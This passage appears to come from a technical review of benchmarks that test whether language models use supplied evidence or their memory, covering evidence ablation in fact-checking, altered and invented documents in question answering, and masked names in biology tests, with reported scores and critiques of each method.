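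Researchers took items that three models had answered correctly and deleted whole sentences or optional phrases, such as dates and adverbs, from the evidence. People then judged whether the remaining evidence still settled the claim. The study included 1,000 items on which all three models kept their verdict. In 430 of these, people found the remaining evidence insufficient, so the models should have abstained. In the other 570, the models were right to keep their verdict, usually because the deleted words were irrelevant and sometimes because the information appeared elsewhere. Of the 1,000 items, 200 had whole sentences deleted from *FEVER* evidence, and the remaining text was still sufficient in 81 of them.

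The models were much more reliable when they abstained. People agreed that the evidence was insufficient in 972 of 1,000 items where all three models abstained. Atanasova and colleagues used this to make training data without further human labels. They deleted text from training items and labelled the results "not enough information" if two other models abstained. Training on these items raised BERT's F1 score, a measure that balances missed and false detections, from 59.5 to 67.2 on the human-checked items from *FEVER*. Its score on ordinary *FEVER* items rose slightly, from 87.2 to 87.9.

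Abstaining when the evidence is complete is a mistake that can have more than one cause. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines 34 supported or refuted claims that the system had labelled "not enough information". The model had received the complete annotated evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these. On the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but the program's own checks replaced that verdict with "not enough information", for example because the model had not marked any passage as agreeing with it. Tests that use abstention to measure evidence use should therefore record the model's verdict before such checks.

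### Deleting the sentences a model cites

Instead of choosing what to delete, a designer can let the model choose. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, call their version of this Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

1. The model reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
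2. The program deletes the cited sentences.
3. The model receives the same claim with what is left of the document, and again gives a verdict and cites sentences.
4. The program repeats the deletion and the question until there have been four rounds after the first verdict.

All the claims are originally supported or refuted, and accuracy always refers to that original verdict. A model that depends on its evidence should therefore score high at the start and close to zero once the evidence has gone. If *a*₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and *a*₁ the accuracy after the first, then

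Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀

For example, Llama-3.1-8B with standard fine-tuning on *FEVER* got 96.2% of verdicts right with the full documents and 85.8% after the first deletion, which removed the sentences it had cited as its reasons. Its sensitivity, the share of its accuracy that it lost, is 1 − 85.8/96.2, or 10.8%.

Deng and colleagues compared this model with several untuned ones, and with a version trained by their own method, REAL. Their published scores imply these accuracies on *FEVER*:

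| Model | Full document | After first deletion | After fourth deletion | Immediate Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.8% |
| Llama, standard fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 10.8% |
| Llama, REAL | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% |

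They conclude that untuned models rely more on what they remember than on the evidence. The later rounds make this doubtful for Gemini and Qwen, two of the four models. If these two were answering from memory, they should have kept their verdicts after the fourth deletion as well, and they almost never did. Their original verdicts may have survived the first deletion because other sentences in the document also settled the claim. Memory, or the wording of the claims, better explains the results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, which at the end still gave the original verdict on about a fifth and a quarter of the claims, respectively.

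The result for standard fine-tuning is the most striking because it shows that a model can judge claims accurately and still have very low sensitivity. The cause is less clear. Deng and colleagues left out all claims whose original verdict was "not enough information", so the training data contained no items for which abstaining was right. The model may have learned to stop using that verdict, which would explain why fine-tuning lowered Llama's sensitivity from 43.8% to 10.8%. Once a model always chooses between "supported" and "refuted", it can often choose correctly from the wording of *FEVER* claims alone, as RoBERTa's 79.1% without any evidence shows. A fairer baseline would include ordinary not-enough-information claims in the fine-tuning data. The model may also have relied on the document while it was complete and used other cues only after the deletion.

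### Training on deletions

REAL stands for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning. It trains a model on each claim twice. With the full document, the target is the right verdict and the sentences that justify it. With those sentences deleted, the target is "not enough information" and no citations. The model is penalized for both kinds of error:

loss = −log *P*(verdict, evidence | claim, full document) − log *P*(not enough information, no evidence | claim, reduced document)

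*FEVER*'s annotators did not mark every sentence that could settle a claim, so deleting only the marked ones would often leave good evidence for the original verdict. Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models look for further evidence and added the sentences that most of them picked.

They trained on *FEVER* alone and also tested on claims about science, climate and COVID-19. Each cell gives accuracy with the full evidence, then Immediate Sensitivity:

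| Dataset | Standard fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|
| *FEVER* | 96.2% / 10.8% | 95.7% / 99.1% |
| SciFact | 90.0% / 9.8% | 89.4% / 92.2% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5% / 3.9% | 74.9% / 95.6% |
| Check-COVID | 87.9% / 9.2% | 88.9% / 92.6% |

With REAL, accuracy changes by at most one point on three datasets but falls by almost ten on Climate-FEVER. The added evidence sentences did not cause the drop, because a model trained with them but without the deletions scored 84.8%. Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several sources instead of a continuous document, so REAL may have abstained when no single sentence was decisive. Every claim in the test was originally supported or refuted, so each abstention counted as an error. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish abstentions that a careful reader would also have made from failures to combine evidence.

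REAL's sensitivity is less surprising because the test deletes evidence in much the same way as the training did. The model was trained to abstain on documents missing their key sentences. The results on the other three datasets usefully show that this behaviour carries over to new subjects, but those tests use the same kind of deletion. A model could also learn to abstain whenever a document has a gap, such as a missing opening sentence. Deleting the same number of uncited sentences would be a good control, since the model should then keep its verdict.

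A sensitivity of 99% may be too high. REAL's citations on *FEVER* covered 86% of the annotated evidence sentences, so the first deletion left some of those sentences in the documents. Atanasova and colleagues' human checks suggest that leftover evidence is sometimes enough to support a verdict. A perfect fact-checker would keep its verdict in those cases, but REAL kept fewer than 1% of its correct verdicts, so it may have been abstaining too readily. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leftover evidence can't always be excluded. Having people read a sample of the reduced documents would show how often it is enough for a verdict.

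Evidence that remains after a deletion can also make a model look less sensitive than it is. On Climate-FEVER, the model with standard fine-tuning cited only 33% of the annotated evidence, so most of it remained after the first deletion. But poor citation explains little of the difference in sensitivity, because the version trained with the added evidence sentences cited 64%, about as much as REAL, and its sensitivity was still only 7.7%.

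Abstaining when evidence is missing is also a different skill from following evidence that points the other way. Deng and colleagues did not test REAL on reversed evidence, and Aarnes and Setty's results are a reason not to assume it would do well. Untuned models can behave quite differently in the two situations. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with false evidence written by GPT-4o. Among claims that a model had judged correctly every time without evidence, Llama 3 8B switched to the wrong verdict on 70% and DeepSeek-V3 on 28%.

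Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the same model, kept more than half of its accuracy on *FEVER* without the cited evidence. The two studies used different claims, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model may answer from memory when evidence is missing and still follow evidence that contradicts that memory.

Sun and colleagues count switching to the false verdict as a failure, but on the symmetric test set it is the right answer. Which is appropriate depends on the instructions and the purpose. A system that checks a report against a company's accounts should follow the accounts, but one that reads arbitrary web pages should sometimes distrust them. To measure evidence use, the prompt should tell the model to judge the claim only by the supplied evidence, so that a verdict that doesn't follow the evidence is clearly an error.

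A model can change its verdict even when the evidence stays the same. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model the same 293 requests a second time, it changed 20 verdicts. Most of the changes cancelled out, so accuracy hardly changed, and a score based on average accuracy is not much affected. A designer who counts individual changes of verdict should repeat some items unaltered to find out how many verdicts change anyway.

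### Giving each claim another item's evidence

Deletion makes the input shorter. Shuffling avoids this by giving each item the evidence of another item, chosen at random, while the question and the right answer stay the same. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, measures the effect as

ΔEvi = accuracy with an item's own evidence − accuracy with another item's evidence

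The second accuracy is an average over several shuffles, eight in this case. If the evidence makes no difference, ΔEvi is about zero. Shao calculated it for five models, which the paper calls readers. The first is a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and the others are pretrained language models:

| Reader | SNLI | *FEVER* |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| ELECTRA-small | 0.26 | 0.64 |
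| SciBERT | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| DistilBERT | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| BERT | 0.37 | 0.68 |

The premises in SNLI help only a reader that can compare them with the hypotheses. The other four readers' results show that premises matter, but a designer who tested only the first reader would conclude that they don't. This is probably because the first reader, a classifier, adds up the effects of single words and so cannot represent whether a hypothesis fits its premise. Every SNLI premise comes with one hypothesis for each label, so the premise alone gives no information about the label. SciBERT's results confirm this, with a score of 33.7% when given only the premise and 59.8% when given only the hypothesis.

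A value near zero can therefore mean that the test can be solved without its evidence or that the reader is too weak to use it. Shao recommends screening a test with a reader that takes little compute, then rerunning it with stronger readers whenever the value is near zero. If the value stays near zero, the designer should investigate further. A clearly positive value is easier to interpret, because it shows that at least this reader's accuracy depends on which evidence it gets.

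When given shuffled evidence, the model in Shao's *FEVER* test abstained on at least 1,980 of 2,000 items. That was sensible, since a passage about another subject gives no evidence about the claim. But it means the drop in accuracy mostly measures whether the model notices that a passage is irrelevant, not how well it understands the evidence.

A test could have equal numbers of the three verdicts and use passages on other subjects for its not-enough-information items. A program could then answer "supported" if the passage mentions the subject of the claim and "not enough information" otherwise. It would get two thirds of the items right with their own evidence and one third after shuffling. Its ΔEvi would be 0.33, although it can't distinguish support from refutation. The symmetric test set and VitaminC would reveal this flaw, because both passages for a claim are about the same subject.

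Shuffling can also reveal problems that a check of the questions misses. Shao's second score measures how well an item's metadata, such as the type of question and the form of the answer, predict its label. It is the accuracy of a predictor based on metadata divided by the accuracy of the full system. In a synthetic version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, this ratio was 0.643. If the full system got everything right, the metadata predictor would score 64.3%, and always giving the most common label would score about 63%, so the metadata seem almost useless. The evidence didn't explain the rest of the system's accuracy either, because ΔEvi was exactly zero, meaning that the system did just as well with other items' evidence. That accuracy must have come from something in the questions that the metadata check missed.

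Shao built this case on purpose and found no existing benchmark that behaves the same way. The case proves that a reassuring metadata check is not enough, but not that the problem is common. A version made from real HotpotQA questions also had a ΔEvi near zero with three of the stronger readers. In that version, 578 of the 600 test items had the same label and a model could score 97.5% from the question alone, so changing the evidence could barely lower accuracy.

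## Document question answering: altered and invented documents

Fact-checking tests supply the evidence, but a working system usually has to find it first. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then answers from these passages, often with citations.

A right answer doesn't show that the model used the passages, because it may have known the answer already. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo multiple-choice questions from weekly news quizzes without documents. The model did better on older quizzes, and its accuracy dropped sharply for news from around March 2023, several months before its stated training cutoff. So even if models need the documents to answer a news test when it is released, newer models trained on the same news may not.

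Citations don't reliably show whether a model took a claim from the passages or from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that four models gave a citation for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. To find out where a claim came from, researchers either alter the documents to contradict what the model remembers or invent documents about things it cannot remember.

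### Replacing the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the first approach in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They used questions that each came with a passage and an answer that was a person, date, number, organization or location. A program replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, which became the new right answer.

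In one example, the question is who the US fought in World War I, and the original passage says that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The altered passage says it declared war on Taiwan instead. A model that follows the altered passage should answer "Taiwan", but the model still answered "Germany".

Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They counted how often it then gave the original answer (*p*ₒ), the substitute (*p*ₛ) or something else, and calculated

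memorization ratio = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Suppose a model gives the substitute for 50 of 100 altered passages, the original answer for 10 and something else for 40. Its memorization ratio is 10/60, or 17%, which is low because the ratio excludes the 40 other answers, even though the model followed the passage only half the time. The real results were similar. T5, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on a collection of search questions, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and gave the original answer up to 20% of the time.

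Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the answers that had been scored as matching neither expected answer. Nearly half did not appear in the passage at all. For example, the model answered "the oiled bird" when the altered passage read that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". A fifth of the 40 were variants of an expected answer that the strict scoring had missed. The changes also made some passages confusing. People picked out the intended answer in 82% of altered passages, compared with 91% of original ones.

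A low ratio can also mean that the model had no answer memorized, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. A model that answers correctly with the original passage may not be able to answer without it. When Abbas and colleagues altered numbers instead of names, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 8.2% of cases overall. The rate was 13.2% for claims that it could also make without any passages and 2.9% for the rest. A designer should therefore ask each question without the passage first, and report results separately for the answers the model knows.

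In the T5 experiments, the memorized answers seem to have come largely from fine-tuning. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on training questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in training. The ratio on training questions rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Adding altered passages to the training data lowered the ratio on training questions to 2.6%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions with new answers from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model became better at reading ordinary passages too.

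Real systems often retrieve several passages, and altering only some of them leaves the original answer available in the rest. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models favoured the original answer in this case, and that the memorization ratio was still 2–15% when every passage had been altered.

Titles can leak the answer as well. In an early version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of passages but not the titles. The text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029, and a model that copied 2016 from the title seemed to be answering from memory. When the researchers also changed the titles and dropped questions that contained the answer, the measured rates of answering from memory roughly halved.

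### Passages written to support a false answer

Replacing a name leaves the rest of the passage intact, and it may no longer make sense. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite passages or write new ones, so that the false information came with supporting detail. The benchmark has about 4,900 items in three tasks:

| Task | Items | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
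| Counterfactual | 1,000 | A passage argues that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a branch floats | The option that the passage supports |
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | The question is about carpooling in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015 | "unknown" |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Two passages give different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi* | "conflict" |

The prompt told models to answer "using only the information provided in the context". In the second and third tasks, it also told them when to reply "unknown" or "conflict".

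In the counterfactual task, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the underlying science questions correctly without a passage. With the false passages, it gave the intended answer to only 47.5%, while people scored 95% on a sample. A model that ignored the passages and repeated GPT-4o's earlier answers would have scored at most 3.7%, so the passages changed at least 44% of GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o was therefore using the passages, but far less consistently than the instructions required. Some passages may have been unclear, since only 68.9% contained the intended answer word for word, but a large gap remained on those that did.

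The other two tasks measure different skills, as these scores show:

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Gemma was nearly as good as GPT-4o at noticing missing information but much worse at noticing contradictions. Phi-3-medium's score on unanswerable questions rises to 25.3% if other ways of expressing "unknown" count as correct, so it failed partly because it didn't follow the format.

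Warning a model about conflicts can lower its accuracy on passages that contain none. When Ming and colleagues added the "conflict" instruction to ordinary passages with a single answer, accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Designers should run the unaltered items with the same instructions as the altered ones.

### When the document is wrong

If a passage has been altered to say that a war was fought with Taiwan instead of Germany, a model that still answers "Germany" may have understood the passage and rejected it as false. Documents contain misprints, outdated figures and lies, and anyone who can edit a web page can put false text in front of a system that retrieves it. A careful reader weighs a passage against what else they know, so better-informed readers will reject more false passages. If a test counts each rejection as a failure, the best-informed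 models can get the worst scores. Training a model to do well on the test could then make it easier to deceive.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a million that the United States declared war on Taiwan that day instead of Germany. Suppose also that 5% of such passages are wrong, and that one in 100 wrong passages names Taiwan. After reading the passage, the odds of Taiwan against Germany are

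(0.000001 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.002

or about 1 to 500. "Germany" is clearly the better answer to a question about history, while "Taiwan" is the only right answer to a question about the passage. Longpre and colleagues accept the objection for deliberately absurd replacements, such as the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven, where a model "may have good reason to doubt" the text.

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedCounterFact, a dataset built from 203 questions about clinical trials. Each question comes with reports of the relevant trials and asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another. The models being tested could also answer "uncertain". A language model replaced the name of the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with a made-up word such as "blirbex", another real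 treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin. This gave 809 items.

Without the reports, the nine models chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. With the reports, they answered much as they did for the real treatments, even when the replacement was a poison. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. With it, every model's share of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments. One model wrote that a "SIM card" might be some flat, absorbable material. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses gave no indication that anything was odd.

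The models seem fairly good at using evidence here, because the trial results had not changed and the models kept following them. Mo and colleagues measure this by the share of answers that match the original right answer. The baseline for that share is 46.3%, which a model would reach by always answering "no difference". The rest of each report was also unchanged, so a model might sometimes have recognised the trial and remembered its result.

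The same results are alarming as a test of medical judgement, because a doctor who read that heroin had improved an outcome would at least question the report. Mo and colleagues think current models put too much weight on following the text, though they don't prescribe how models should respond to every false document.

GPT-4o often rejected the claim that wood is magnetic, while these models accepted that bowling balls work as medicine. The models and prompts differed, but the available answers may also help explain the contrast. The science questions included the true answer as an option. In the trial questions, a model has no result for bowling balls to recall, so it can only follow the reports or answer "uncertain".

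### The same conflict under different instructions

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, tested whether models adjust to what a task requires. They first found facts that a model stated consistently when asked in several ways. For each fact, they prepared a passage that agreed with the model, a plausible one that contradicted it and an absurd one that contradicted it. For example, a model might believe that flying boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, while the absurd passage says that they come from an alien dance party. The passages then appeared in five tasks with different right answers:

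| Task | Right answer when passage and memory conflict |
|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | The passage's answer |
| Answer only from the passage | The passage's answer |
| Answer only from memory | The model's own answer |
| Use both passage and memory | Both answers, with the conflict explained |
| Answer from two conflicting passages | Both answers, with the conflict explained |

Conflict barely affected copying, but it lowered scores on tasks that required more knowledge. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones, so it sometimes didn't follow the passage when it should have. When told to use only its memory, it scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible contradictions, so it often followed plausible passages that it should have ignored.

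The results partly address the objection. A model with good judgement could reject the dance party when asked about Phobos and still report it when asked what the passage says. GPT-5.2's errors on the passage-only task are therefore failures to do what the task required, even if its beliefs about Phobos are sensible.

### Answers that object to the document

Abbas and colleagues find a number that appears in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, change it throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the new number, it used the passages, and if it gives the old one, it answered from memory. Some models repeat the document's claim and add that it is wrong, which the researchers saw almost entirely in Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tested.

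In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, Qwen2.5-14B gave the new number, stated the old one and objected to the source. Smaller Qwen models did so once between them, and Llama 3.1 8B did so five times. The original scoring rule discarded such answers because they contained both numbers. How a designer treats them has a large effect on the result:

| Treatment of the 140 objections | Answers from memory | Answers counted | Rate |
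|---|---|---|---|
| Count as using the passages | 56 | 420 | 13.3% |
| Leave out | 56 | 280 | 20.0% |
| Count as answering from memory | 196 | 420 | 46.7% |

Abbas and colleagues chose the first option, which is the right one for measuring evidence use because a model can't report the changed number without reading the passage. Three people labelled a sample of answers and often disagreed. Their majority label differed from the automatic one in 20 cases. In 15 of those, the answer followed the passage while objecting to it, and the majority counted it as coming from memory.

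Reporting five outcomes separately is better: the document's answer alone, the document's answer with an objection, the remembered answer alone, both answers with no indication of which came from the document, and anything else, including a refusal. Either of the first two shows that the model read the document.

As in fact-checking, the prompt should make clear that the answer should come from the document. The first question can be which country the US fought according to the passage, even if the passage seems wrong. A separate question can then be whether the passage is accurate. A model that answers "Taiwan" to the first question and "no, it was Germany" to the second has used the passage and still identified its error. A model that answers "Germany" to the first question has failed, regardless of its second answer.

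Scoring can go wrong even when the prompt is clear. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o, the grader, rejected an answer that repeated the passage faithfully because the advice was harmful. To avoid this problem, they used multiple-choice questions in most of their tasks.

The size of the alteration also matters. When Abbas and colleagues changed dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-14B answered from memory in 8.5% of cases. With changes of 120 to 200 years, the rate rose to 17.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 4.6% to 16.3%. Small, plausible changes therefore measure evidence use better, because large ones partly measure whether a model notices absurdities.

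### Invented news

Invented documents avoid the objection because they contradict nothing the model learned in training. For *NeoQA*, GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional news timelines of ten events each, and 1,800 articles about them. A program checked the names against Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. To keep the stories from following real events under new names, GPT-4o proposed several mutually incompatible continuations after each event, and the program picked one at random.

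Many questions require two facts from different articles. In one timeline, a blogger called Selvia Renek publishes an investigation that spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. In a later article, she questions whether a new certification programme is robust enough. The test question is what the person who wrote the #SourcingScandal investigation doubted about the programme. Each question has seven options: the right answer, five wrong ones and "unanswerable".

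"Unanswerable" becomes the right answer if the designers leave out the articles containing either fact. It is also right for altered questions with a false premise, such as one asking what Renek doubted about the programme's cost, and for questions that ask for more detail than the articles give. The overall score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions (*A*) and on unanswerable ones (*U*):

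score = 2*AU* / (*A* + *U*)

A model that always answers has a *U* of zero, and one that always abstains has an *A* of zero, so both score zero.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4 Turbo (sample of 499) |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts, both supplied | 79.4% | 88% |
| Time between events, both dates supplied | 67.3% | 84% |
| Two facts, at least one missing | 41.7% | 25.3% |
| Time between events, a date missing | 62.1% | 58% |
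| False premise | 38.6% | 15% |
| Too specific | 26.7% | 15% |
| Overall score | 53.2 | 42.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo was better at answering but worse at abstaining, so its overall score was lower. Qwen2.5-32B scored highest of the seven smaller models that Glockner and colleagues tested in full. All these models are from 2024 or earlier.

The most revealing errors occurred when the documents contained the answer but not the link to it. Without the article connecting Renek to the hashtag, nothing shows that she is the person in the question. In 70–91% of their errors on such items, models gave the answer that would have been right with complete evidence. They had found an article about someone criticising a certification programme and assumed that this was the right person. A test with only complete evidence would mark this shortcut as correct.

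Inventing the documents doesn't prevent good guesses, however. Without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo got 53.6% of the two-fact questions right in a four-option version, where chance is 25%. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions or options, and suspect that a model can pick out the right answer because a similar model wrote the options. On questions about the time between events, GPT-4 Turbo scored 24.4%, no better than chance. A test built on invented documents therefore needs a partial-input baseline, especially if a language model wrote the test.

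Invented documents also stop being new once they enter training data. Glockner and colleagues released theirs in encrypted form to delay this.

### One template with real and fictitious names

A lower score on invented documents doesn't show that memory was helping on the real ones, because the invented questions may simply be harder. An earlier benchmark, CofCa, found a gap between real and fictitious material but used different questions for each. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, argue that this difference could explain the whole gap, and use paired versions of the same questions instead:

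1. They took 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each.
2. They marked every name, number and date, turning each text and its questions into a template.
3. They wrote rules for the replacements. If nine injured and five dead make fourteen casualties, for example, the new numbers must also add up, and events must stay in order.
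4. A program filled each template ten times with fictitious names and new numbers, giving 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the 1,200 real ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed correction, and the checking took about 200 hours. Each fictitious question requires the same steps as its real counterpart, and the new numbers stay within a limited range of the old ones, so the difficulty should be nearly the same.

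All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions:

| Model | Real | Fictitious | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |

Although the drops are small in percentage points, Claude's error rate rose by more than three quarters, from 4.3% to 7.7%. The averages also include questions whose answers stay the same after the replacement and questions with no answer in the text. On reasoning questions whose answers change, every model's score dropped by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points, for a small model on questions that required inference.

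If unfamiliar names made a text harder to follow in general, scores should also have fallen on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, but only three of the nine models had a clear drop there. Mistakes in the fictitious answer keys could produce the same pattern, and having people answer both versions would help rule this out.

Tighidet and colleagues also checked how often models that failed a fictitious reasoning question had given the answer from the real version. This happened in only 1.0–3.2% of failures, which they take as evidence that recalling stored answers is not the main problem. The result is weaker evidence about how models answered the real questions. A model could have recalled all the real answers about Apollo and still not repeated them for an invented space programme, because the invented text contains little that would trigger that recall.

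Documents with a mixture of real and invented details are more likely to trigger such memories. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Conflict with remembered facts probably explains the dip. Partial replacement can increase the influence of memory, so designers who want to remove that influence are better off replacing every detail.

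### Admitting only questions that need the documents

Inventing a convincing research paper would be much harder than inventing a news story. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, used real theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and tested each question before admitting it to their benchmark, DeR². Doctoral students wrote a question from a paper, its answer and a list of the concepts needed to solve it. A screening model, such as DeepSeek-R1, then tried the question under two conditions:

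- With the question alone, it had to fail all three attempts.
- With the concepts supplied, it had to succeed at least once in three attempts and fail at least once.

The first condition removes questions the model can already answer. The second removes questions it can't solve even with help, including many with a wrong answer key. The filter that Asadi and colleagues applied to image benchmarks had only the first kind of condition, so it tended to keep questions with wrong keys. After a question was admitted, the students collected documents that contain the concepts and others on the same topic that don't.

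Three attempts are few, though. If the screening model solves a question with probability *p* alone and *q* with the concepts, and the attempts are independent, the question passes with probability

(1 − *p*)³ × 3*q*(1 − *q*)

A question that the model never solves alone but solves half the time with the concepts passes 75% of the time. A question that it solves 30% of the time with or without the concepts still passes 22% of the time. A reviewer repeated the tests, which would lower these figures to about 56% and 5%. The rule also tends to reject questions that become easy with the concepts. A question that the model solves 90% of the time with them passes at most 27% of the time, although it may depend on its evidence more than any other. Requiring at least one failure with the concepts keeps the benchmark difficult but doesn't test whether the evidence is necessary.

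The screening also applies only to the model that did it. Ying and colleagues tested 14 other models, including newer ones:

| Material supplied | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 55.9% | 65.8% | 64.2% |
| Relevant and irrelevant documents | 51.2% | 71.1% | 53.7% |
| Relevant documents only | 62.9% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| List of concepts | 75.4% | 83.8% | 80.9% |

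On average, these models answered more than half of the questions without any documents, even though the screening model had failed each question three times in a row. Designers who screen questions this way should therefore also test every model without documents, and report that score next to the score with documents.

Most models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. Ying and colleagues think the documents disrupt reasoning that would otherwise have succeeded. But the researchers shortened long inputs to 30,000 characters by cutting out the middle, so some of the loss may come from evidence that never reached the model.

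## Life-science benchmarks with the names hidden

Biology tests mostly use real genes, drugs and trials, because inventing a gene would also mean inventing decades of plausible experiments on it. A designer can keep the real data but hide which gene, drug or trial they describe. Brilli and Georgila did this to find out whether agents (models that work through a task in several steps, often with tools) that judge drug programmes and genes reason from the supplied data or recognise the names.

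Their main test has 286 items, each about a gene and a disease. In each item, a drug that acts on the gene's product has completed Phase II, the stage of trials that usually gives the first good evidence of whether a drug works. The agent must predict whether the programme went any further. It receives a dossier of genetic data, such as the number of known links between the gene and similar diseases, the years of these findings and the frequency of the relevant variants. The answers come from drug-development records that Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) took from a commercial database for *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*.

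### Six versions of an item

| Condition | What the agent receives | What the result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Names and dossier | This is the benchmark's ordinary score |
| Blind | The same dossier, with meaningless codes for the names | A drop means that the score depended on the names, or that the codes made the dossier harder to use |
| Delete | Names, and a note that there is no dossier | A change may come from the missing data or from the shorter prompt |
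| Placebo | Names, and another item's dossier | A score close to the ordinary one suggests that the dossier's content made little difference |
| Recall | Names, and a request for the recorded outcome | Accurate answers show that the agent may already know the result |
| Positive control | An added line that gives the right answer 95% of the time | If accuracy doesn't rise, the experiment can't detect evidence use |

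The blind condition replaces the names of genes, diseases, traits and sources but leaves every number in the dossier unchanged. Brilli and Georgila add the recall probe only when hiding the names lowers the score.

### A dossier with little information

With Claude Opus 5, the agent answered 78.3% of the clinical items correctly as written and 53.1% with the names hidden. Always giving the more common outcome would score 52.1%. Given the names but no dossier, the agent scored 83.6%.

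The agent could clearly do well without the dossier. But its blinded score doesn't show that it failed to read the data, because the data hardly predicted the outcome. Brilli and Georgila trained a simple classifier on 17 genetic features, and it scored 49.5% on these items, no better than guessing. A single field marking drugs for rare diseases scored 58.2%, more than the blinded agent. Minikel and colleagues found that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market, but little of that advantage seems to carry over to this task.

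A designer can check whether the evidence determines the answer before testing any agent. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) did this for BAISBench, whose questions come with measurements of gene activity in individual cells. A statistic computed from the data could settle only 22 of the 193 questions, and for four of those the data did not support the official answer.

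Brilli and Georgila also tried false names, which lowered accuracy to 20.2%, far below chance. This would happen if most of the false names belonged to pairs with the opposite outcome and the agent answered based on the name. Its average stated confidence was 71.1%, almost the same as the 72.5% it gave with the right names, so the problem could not have been detected from its confidence.

An agent with web access could also look up the outcome. Brilli and Georgila had only told the agent not to use the network, so they repeated 150 items with complete logs and found no searches. The scores were similar to those from the first run, at 76.0% as written, 56.0% blinded and 80.7% without the dossier.

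### Asking for the recorded outcome

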